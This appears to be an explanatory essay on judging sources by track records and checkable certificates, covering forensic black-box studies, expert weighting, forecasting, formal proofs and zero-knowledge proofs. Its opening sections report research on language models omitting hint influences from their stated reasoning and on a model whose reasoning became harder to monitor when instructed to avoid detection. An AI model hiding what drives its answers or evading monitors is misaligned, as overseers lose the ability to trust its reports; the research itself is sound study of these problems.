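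Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the hinted option. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 69.7% of these responses as acknowledging the hint, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double its rate in Anthropic's test. Young's explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test.

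The scoring method makes a large difference to the results. Young's second method counted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases overall. For the hint about the professor, it found them in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% for the first method, in which a judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own work.

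Users of these models may see even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

Hint tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning often rationalises an answer after the fact, but it also cites Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate the problem. One reason may be that a model can leave out an influence without stating a false cause. For example, a hint could settle a close call between two options that the model had compared just as it described. The tests also need models that follow hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all,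 which leaves few cases to score. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes that report but defends the method.

### Explanations as predictions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for false explanations without planting anything. In one case, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it 30 times out of 30, and its stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it 4 times out of 30.

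An accurate causal report should help a reader predict changes like this one. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict which edits to the question would change that behaviour. The explanations did not help models that could already see the original exchange. The researchers then trained the two models on explanations that another model had reached by editing the questions and seeing what changed. After this training, the two models' explanations improved the predictions of the weakest of the five models but misled the strongest ones.

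They also made a comparison much like the one between Bellows's participants and outsiders. They trained a model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model had no advantage over the second, although another team using the same two models had found one in tests with planted hints.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) provides better evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers trained models to make choices, for instance between flats, according to randomly chosen weights for features such as ceiling height. The models could then report the weights fairly well without seeing any of their earlier choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense. This shows that a model can have some access to what drives its decisions, but a user would still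 need to know whether the model uses that access when it gives an ordinary explanation.

### When the working is needed

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard to do without paper, so a person's written working shows a good deal about how she got the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which argues that people should treat a model's written reasoning more like a scratchpad and less like the model's account of itself.

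METR gave models questions they couldn't answer without the clues provided. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. A hint that names an option requires no working, so a model that scores low on the hint test may still write much more revealing reasoning on harder tasks.

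Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The results varied greatly by task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires heavier computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after their answers were settled. Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning can be incomplete. A model may write out every step of a calculation but not explain why it used one starting assumption rather than another.

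Developers also read this text to catch models breaking rules, and it can serve that purpose without including every cause of an answer. They may be able to learn less from it in a newer model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

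The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. The findings are therefore evidence about what monitors could miss if the model misbehaved, but provide little evidence about how often it does. OpenAI suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which would be consistent with METR's result.

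### Judging the argument on its merits

An evaluator who can check an entire argument doesn't need to know whether it was the real cause of the conclusion. A false account of how an answer was reached also doesn't reliably show that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers across several models and sets of questions. It also found that models tended to be less certain of an answer when it depended on steps other than those meant to support it.

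But many arguments only make their conclusions more likely, and then it matters how the source found them. Suppose a consultant earns a fee if a merger goes ahead, decides to recommend it for that reason, and then looks for arguments. She can find three true points in favour of 95% of good mergers and 80% of bad ones. The board can verify the points but can't tell how much they matter. Her three points should multiply the board's odds that the merger is good by only about 1.2. If she instead weighed the evidence first and would make such a case for 95% of good mergers and 20% of bad ones, the same points should multiply the odds by almost 5. A board that doesn't know which kind of consultant it hired can ask somebody else for the three best points against the merger.

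## Testing sources on questions with known answers

A board that can't tell how its consultant reached her advice can still find out how often she is right. It could give her the files on 50 old mergers, with the names removed, and compare her recommendations with what happened. Researchers call this a black-box study: they give a source cases whose answers they already know, ignore how it reasons, and count its mistakes. The method works as well on a radiologist's hunches as on a neural network. Forensic scientists have argued about it more than most, because courts convict people partly on judgements that examiners can't fully explain.

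### Fingerprints from known fingers

Police often find only a smudged or partial fingerprint at a crime scene. An examiner compares it with a clearer print from a known person and decides, mostly by trained judgement, whether the same finger left both. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit made one error in 11 million cases, but nobody had tested examiners on a large scale.

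Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported the first such test in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). The researchers, from the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. The researchers made the non-matching pairs difficult by searching a database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, answer "inconclusive", or reject a print as too poor to use.

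In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners declared six false matches, or about 0.15%. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches they compared. Although 85% of examiners made this second mistake at least once, 65% of examiners said they weren't aware of ever having made it since their training. Examiners seldom find out that they wrongly ruled someone out, which may be why those with longer experience were not significantly more accurate.

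The probability that a declared match is wrong depends on how many of the comparisons are true matches, so it differs from the 0.15%. In this test, 59% of the comparisons were true matches, and 99.8% of the matches that examiners declared were correct. The published figures imply that examiners recognised about 62% of the true matches. If they performed equally well but only one comparison in 100 were a true match, as might happen when a computer supplies lookalikes from a database, about 19% of declared matches would be wrong.

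A second examiner could catch many of these errors. No two examiners declared the same false match. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), some of the examiners judged the same pairs again months later. They repeated none of the four false matches they saw again, but they repeated 30% of the false exclusions. Multiplying two examiners' error rates would understate how often both are wrong, because some pairs mislead many people. If their mistakes were independent, both would rule out a true match about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%.

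The second examiner also has to work without knowing the first one's answer. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. Reviewers partly blamed confirmation bias, and the FBI now requires a blind second examination in some cases.

### What the President's council required

In 2016 a group of scientists and engineers who advised the US president, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), made such tests the standard for forensic methods that rely on human judgement. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) says that a method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that:

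- the same examiner tends to reach the same answer twice;
- different examiners tend to reach the same answer;
- examiners are accurate, at a level that researchers have measured and that suits the method's intended use.

Researchers can test each step of a method that consists of fixed steps, but when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST accepts only black-box studies by more than one research group. An examiner's experience, certificates and agreement with colleagues can't replace these studies. Foundational validity shows only that a method can work. PCAST uses the term "validity as applied" for the separate question of whether a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in a particular case.

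PCAST wanted juries to hear the highest error rate that the data reasonably allow, and not just the rate that researchers observed.

| Study | False matches among definite answers | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, fingerprints | 6 in 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints | 42 in 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms | 22 in 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

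The false-match rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by more than a factor of ten. Clerical mistakes may explain some of the difference, since the Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of their 42 false matches were errors in recording an answer. Without those 35, the upper bound on that study's rate would be 1 in 73. PCAST objected to dropping errors after seeing the results, and a recording error could also put an innocent person under suspicion.

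PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid, though less accurate than jurors probably believed. Firearms comparison fell short of the standard for validity because only one well-designed study supported it. Bitemark comparison fell far short, and the few existing studies typically found false match rates above 10%.

### How much a clean record rules out

A test can produce no errors at all and still leave room for a substantial error rate. If a source's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets 300 cases in a row right is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. The largest *e* that a clean record doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

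(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 0.01.

A source that makes no errors in 300 cases could still be wrong about 1% of the time. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper bound on the error rate. In a real example from PCAST, Australian examiners made no errors in 444 comparisons of dissimilar prints, which put the upper bound at 1 in 148. Testers would need about three million uses without a failure to show in this way that a program fails less than once in a million uses, so black-box studies are of little help with rare but grave errors.

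The same arithmetic applies to someone who spot-checks a long report, whether a consultant or a language model wrote it. If 10% of its claims are false and she checks 20 at random, the probability that she finds nothing wrong is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

She would have to check 29 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If she checks 20 and they are all true, she can be 95% confident only that no more than 14% of the report's claims are false. Her sample also has to be random. Most people check what is easy to look up, such as dates, and a report may be more accurate about dates than about other things. If the conclusion depends on one claim, she should check that claim whatever the sample shows.

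These bounds allow only for chance and assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the source will judge later. In the FBI study, four of the five crime-scene prints that led to false matches came from galvanised metal, but only 18% of the crime-scene prints in the different-finger pairs did. If galvanised metal also accounted for 18% of the comparisons, the error rate was at least 0.5% on that metal and at most 0.06% on other surfaces. A juror who hears the average error rate would trust a print from galvanised metal too much.

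### What the forensic professions objected to

Prosecutors and forensic scientists criticised the council's report soon after it appeared. NDAA (2016), the response of the US prosecutors' association, complained that PCAST had "unilaterally imposed" its criteria. It also argued that PCAST had wrongly treated these disciplines as branches of metrology, the science of measurement, when philosophers disagree about what counts as science. That dispute matters little to a defendant, because an examiner's claim that two bullets came from one gun is either true or false, and one can ask how often such claims are true without deciding whether the work is a science.

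Other critics thought that experience, training and research on how fingerprints vary could establish validity without a black-box study. PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had identified another way to measure how often examiners are right. Some compared their work to medicine, where doctors often act on experience before anyone has run a clinical trial. PCAST answered that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, and may rely on hunches, whereas the federal rules of evidence require an expert witness to use reliable methods.

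A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would use up money needed to study how examiners reach their answers, and so delay the move to objective methods. PCAST partly agreed, saying that once black-box studies have established a method's validity, as they have for fingerprints, more of them are worth less than work on replacing human judgement. The US Justice Department had claimed that PCAST ignored many suitable studies, but when PCAST asked for them, the department said it had none to add.

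PCAST had good reason to reject closed-set tests, in which the true source of every bullet or cartridge case is among the samples. Examiners can then answer by elimination. According to PCAST, such tests had understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

### Counting "inconclusive" answers

An examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every question would never declare a false match. In the FBI study, individual examiners gave a definite answer on anywhere from 7% to 96% of the pairs of prints that came from different fingers.

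Khan and Carriquiry note in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) that researchers almost always count an inconclusive answer as correct. This choice can greatly change an error rate. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, declare one false match, rule out a match 39 times and answer "inconclusive" 60 times. The error rate is 1% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 2.5% if researchers leave them out, and 61% if they count as errors.

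Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that inconclusive answers are potential errors, since the marks may have contained enough information for a definite answer. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that researchers can leave inconclusive answers out when calculating error rates, because an examiner who says "inconclusive" hasn't asserted anything false.

Bayes' rule lets a juror treat "inconclusive" as a third answer with its own likelihood ratio. The juror needs to know how often examiners give each answer when the guns are the same and when they are different. In a 2023 experiment by Max Guyll and colleagues, 228 firearms examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. More than 99% of their definite answers were correct. But when the cases came from different guns, the examiners correctly ruled out a match only 63.5% of the time, and they answered "inconclusive" about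 six times as often as when the same gun had fired both. An inconclusive answer should therefore divide the odds that the same gun fired both cases by about six.

Jurors are unlikely to hear it that way. According to Lab Manager, Andrew Smith and Gary Wells reanalysed the data, and Wells called it a terrible injustice that innocent people counting on a report that clears their gun receive an inconclusive one. The factor of six probably varies between tests, because it depends on how cautious the examiners were in that one. *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence* (Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the statistical methods that Guyll and colleagues used to interpret their results.

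### Volunteers who know they are being tested

Examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock firearms cases into its examiners' ordinary work. According to Undark (2026), some practitioners had considered this practically impossible. The first results, published in 2022, included no false matches or false exclusions, which counts in the profession's favour.

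Examiners sometimes recognised a mock case, though. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) reported that examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 56% of comparisons when they had recognised the test and 39% when they hadn't. If people avoid definite answers when they know they are being tested, a study that counts inconclusive answers as correct will make them look more accurate than they are in real casework. But the recognised cases were not a random sample, and whatever made them look odd may also have made them harder to judge.

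Khan and Carriquiry add that examiners volunteer for these studies and often leave questions unanswered. They found evidence that the examiners who make the most errors also skip the most questions. One large firearms study accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had been involved in court cases, and only 38% both belonged to the association and had a public employer.

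Cuellar, Vanderplas and Luby (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, concluded from such flaws that the existing studies can't show whether firearms comparison is valid. Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in the commentary *Towards cumulative forensic science*, point out that one could read this as saying that some flawed studies are useful only for planning better ones. That would go too far, because a bad score on a test that a flaw has made too easy is strong evidence of poor performance, even though a good score on it means little. Several of the bitemark studies used closed sets, for example, and examiners still made many false matches.

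### Giving experts weight by their answers to seed questions

Some questions, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt violently this month, have answers that nobody can check before they are needed. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to combine experts' opinions on such questions by first testing the experts on related ones, which he calls seed questions. The person running the exercise knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

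For each seed question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert expects the truth to fall outside her range about twice. Cooke then calculates two scores:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, fit the true answers as poorly as this expert did.
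- **Information** measures how narrow her ranges are, compared with spreading belief evenly over all plausible values.

An expert's weight is her accuracy multiplied by her information, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. Cooke scales the weights so they add up to one and uses them to average the experts' probabilities on the question of interest.

The example below shows how sharply the weights given to two sources can differ. Ada's ranges miss the true answer on three of 20 questions. Ben's ranges are much narrower but miss it on eight, four times too high and four times too low.

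| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 99% |
| Ben | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

Ben's precision hardly helps him, because accuracy scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while information scores usually differ by much less. One or two experts out of ten often receive nearly all the weight.

The weighted average naturally does well on the seed questions that determined its weights, so a fairer test sets the weights with some seed questions and scores the result on others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time, and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his weights, because leaving out a question that Ben got badly wrong raises Ben's weight for that question.

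Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, which gave about twice as much information but scored only about three-quarters as high on accuracy. Colson and Cooke also judged success by accuracy multiplied by information, which is the quantity that the method rewards. Someone who prefers a wide range that contains the truth could reasonably choose equal weights.

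The method's critics have also questioned whether seed questions resemble the real question. A volcanologist who can estimate gas readings from past eruptions may be no better than her colleagues at predicting the next eruption. Cross-validation can't settle this, because it only shows whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Still, if an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value 40% of the time on questions in her own field, her next range deserves less trust than she gives it.

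### Forecasters over twenty years

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions over about twenty years from 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their predictions were little more accurate than assigning equal probabilities to the possible outcomes, and less accurate than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events that they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who appeared often in the media tended to be less accurate than their colleagues.

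Tetlock also found that forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. When an expert has no track record, a listener can look at whether the expert draws on many ideas, though this is only a tendency and doesn't reliably show who will be accurate.

A later tournament showed that some people do have lasting skill. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency paid for teams to forecast world events, and Tetlock's team picked out the top 2% of its forecasters each year. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Dan Gardner, 2015) reports that about 70% of them kept that standing the following year. If their scores had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Luck can't explain such a difference, but the organisers had also put these forecasters in teams with one another, which probably improved their results.

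Most of the tournament's questions were about events within the next year or so. In the earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. So a forecaster's excellent record of predicting elections a month ahead is weak evidence that her predictions about the next fifty years are accurate.

### When a good record misleads

A record also has to be long enough to distinguish skill from luck, especially when someone has chosen it for being good. If 1,000 people guess ten coin tosses each, about one of them will get all ten right. An investor who hears only from that person needs to know how many others tried, or see how he does on the next ten, before she credits him with skill.

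Huang's *Track Records* shows that records can mislead even when everyone can see all of them. In a computer simulation, scientists estimated how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin, saw how well everyone had predicted earlier tosses, and moved towards the estimates of those with the best records. On average, they ended up less accurate than scientists who relied only on their own tosses. Some had good records early on through luck, and their mistaken estimates spread. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar that the records could no longer show who was best.

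The scientists became much more accurate when they waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Making half of them choose their advisers at random helped less. A layperson doesn't influence what scientists think, but if she trusts the people scientists admire, she may adopt their early mistake.

Huang also mentions simpler problems. A leading scientist may attempt only very hard questions and so have a worse record than a mediocre one. Experts may publicise their controversial opinions and keep quiet about the safe ones, so outsiders see an unrepresentative sample of their beliefs.

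Even a long and complete record can become irrelevant when conditions change. PCAST examined computer programs that work out whose DNA is in a mixed sample. It found good evidence that they worked for samples from up to three people, if the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. In a New York murder case, two of these programs reached different conclusions about a sample to which the defendant might have contributed about 1%. One program's developer told PCAST that testing was unnecessary, because it was mathematically impossible for his method to implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the mathematics depends on assumptions about DNA samples, which only tests can check.

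### Fields where outsiders have no test

All these methods need someone who knows the right answers. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field "obvious" if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed. Most people can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Nguyen thinks likely examples include particle physics, abstract painting and number theory, and says a sound number theory proof looks to him like machine-generated garbage.

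Outsiders can sometimes test a field they can't judge directly by looking at results in a related field that they can judge. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. DNA analysis made hair comparison testable in a similar way. For decades, FBI examiners had judged under a microscope whether two hairs looked alike, and nobody could say how often they were wrong. A 2002 FBI study used DNA to check and found that in 11% of the cases where examiners couldn't distinguish the hairs, the hairs had come from different people.

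Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is subtle and has no such link to an obvious field. Morality and art criticism may be islands. A test of moral experts would need an answer key, and only people who already had good moral judgement could write a reliable one. If anyone else wrote it, the test would measure how far the experts agreed with that person.

Nguyen thinks some philosophers are too pessimistic when they conclude that expert advice on an island is useless because the people who need it can't find it. He argues that someone with fairly good judgement can recognise a somewhat better adviser. But a person with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make her judgement worse. This can happen even if she is honest and careful, and she will have no failed prediction or crashed plane from which to learn that something is wrong.

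## Mathematical results checked without following the reasoning

As Nguyen says, outsiders struggle to judge work in number theory. Specialists have a similar difficulty when a proof is too long for any of them to read. Since the 1970s, they have accepted some results on other grounds, including computer calculations and programs that check proofs.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. No country in that map could have only three neighbours, because you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours hadn't used. Appel and Haken listed more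 than 1,800 arrangements of countries and argued that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them but could not contain any, so no such map exists.

They did the first half of this argument largely by hand, over hundreds of pages. A computer did the second half in about 1,200 hours. For each arrangement, it went through the colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and tested whether four colours were also enough for the countries inside, swapping colours elsewhere if necessary. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, so repeating the work by hand was impractical.

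The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end, and nobody had surveyed this one. In his view, mathematicians who accept the theorem have changed what they mean by a proof, and they know the theorem partly through an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

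Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not whether it is one, so Appel and Haken had only introduced a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that a reader who accepts a long calculation assumes whoever did it was careful. These replies seem right about how novel the proof was, because mathematicians were already relying on work they hadn't checked, as Hardwig's physicists do.

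In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge extended to computers his view that we are entitled by default to accept testimony. He denied that relying on a computer makes the resulting knowledge empirical. A mathematician has to look at the printout, just as she has to look at the page when she reads an ordinary proof, but in Burge's view looking gives her access to the result without being part of her justification for it. The entitlement lapses if she has reason to doubt the program. Burge and Tymoczko could therefore agree on how probable the theorem is and still disagree about whether knowledge of it is empirical.

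The half of Appel and Haken's proof that people could read turned out to be weaker than the computer's half. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, who had checked about 40% of the hand-made half for a thesis, found a significant error in it, which Appel and Haken later repaired. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and had a computer check both halves. This is only one case, but it counts against preferring surveyable proofs for their accuracy.

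### What the Kepler referees could not certify

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees never would, because they had "run out of energy".

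MacPherson also explained that the 99% came from the referees' checks of many individual claims, some of which took weeks and all of which turned out to be right. This is good evidence that Hales was careful, but weaker evidence that the whole proof holds, because one bad step can ruin it. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a referee who checks 1,000 at random will miss the mistake 90% of the time.

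Hales responded by starting a project to have a computer check both the text and the calculations. His team finished in 2014, and 22 authors published the result in 2017. They had reorganised the argument and published a list of errors in the original. The formal proof therefore establishes Kepler's conjecture by a revised argument, but it doesn't show that every line the referees had struggled with was correct.

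### A long argument and a small checker

Hales's team used proof assistants, programs in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language. A typical proof assistant has a small core program, called the kernel, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a few rules of inference. The rest of the software helps users find the steps. It can be large and contain many faults without letting a bad proof through, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. The kernel of HOL Light, the main assistant in the Kepler project, is only about 400 lines long. A sceptic can read those lines instead of 3 gigabytes of programs and data. She still has to trust the computer that runs them, but she can repeat the check on another.

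She also has to make sure that nobody has cheated. Lean, the proof assistant that most recent work uses, lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. This is easy to check, because Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem on request.

It is harder to know whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to state Fermat's last theorem for cubes, which says that no two positive cubes add up to another cube, but forgets to write "positive". Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, a program could disprove the formal version in one line without showing anything about the actual theorem. The kernel can't detect the mistake because it has only the formal version, so a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

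People often make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed them. The researchers then asked AI models to look for mistakes, and found mistranslations in 11 of the 50 papers. In seven others the translation was faithful, but the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also mentions a public collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers had already merged 511 corrections of this kind.

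A formal proof of the right statement may still not support the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a short proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the written proof used a false factorisation, and the chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct one. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have thought the written proof was sound.

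They found similar mismatches in a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five. Elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

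A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in her own work cannot rely on the formal proof to show that the estimate is true. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down.

### Certificates

A formal proof is an example of a certificate, since others can check it without knowing how anyone found it. The simplest certificates are in arithmetic. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that

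2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Trying every odd number in turn would take about 97 million divisions to reach the smaller one. Checking his answer means multiplying a 9-digit number by a 12-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The check works whether or not Cole was honest, and however he found the factors.

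Most mathematical questions don't have answers like this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes a set of open problems for testing AI systems, says that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement. A formal proof can then serve as the certificate, but someone has to produce it, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes formalising a major result as "essentially an entirely separate project".

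### Convincing someone who sees almost nothing

A verifier can sometimes save even more work by checking at random. Suppose a program claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and that the answer is *C*. Doing this again by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a shortcut. The verifier writes down a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, and checks whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong anywhere, this check fails at least half the time. The chance that a wrong answer survives 20 checks with independent lists is at most

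(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

The verifier's confidence should still depend on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand. But even if she had given it only a 1 in 1,000 chance, 20 successful rounds should make her about 99.9% sure, although she hasn't followed any of the original calculation.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier becomes convinced that a claim is true and learns nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A standard illustration uses a colour-blind man with two balls that look identical to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, his friend can only guess, and will be wrong about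 half the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, the man has excellent evidence that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Manuel Blum showed in 1986 how to do this for mathematical proofs. His method uses a network of towns and roads. The prover claims to know a round trip that visits every town exactly once, but doesn't want to reveal it. Each round goes as follows:

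1. The prover draws a copy of the network with the towns' names shuffled, and covers every part of it.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover uncovers everything and shows how she shuffled the names, so the verifier can see that it is a true copy.
4. On tails, she uncovers only the roads on her route. The verifier sees a complete round trip but can't tell which towns are which.

A prover who knows no such route can prepare a true copy of the network and fail when the coin lands tails, or draw a false network that has a round trip and fail when it lands heads. Either way, the verifier catches her half the time. Any claim that a statement has a formal proof of at most a certain length can be turned into a network that has a round trip only if the proof exists. So a mathematician could in principle convince a rival that she has proved a theorem without showing him any of the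 proof.

These guarantees depend on the procedure, because the prover can cheat every time if she can predict the coin or change what is under the covers. In practice, encryption replaces the covers, so the verifier must also assume that the prover can't break it.

### Do mathematicians have good reason to want more?

Mathematicians generally don't accept a random test as a proof, even when the chance of error is tiny. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for this. One way to test whether a large number is prime is to pick a smaller number at random and do a calculation with it. If the large number isn't prime, the calculation will reveal this at least three times in four, so a number that isn't prime has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten rounds. Yet mathematicians accept proofs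 that run to thousands of pages, where the chance of an undetected mistake is surely greater. Wanting certainty therefore can't justify rejecting the test while accepting those proofs. Neither can wanting understanding, since many ordinary proofs don't provide it.

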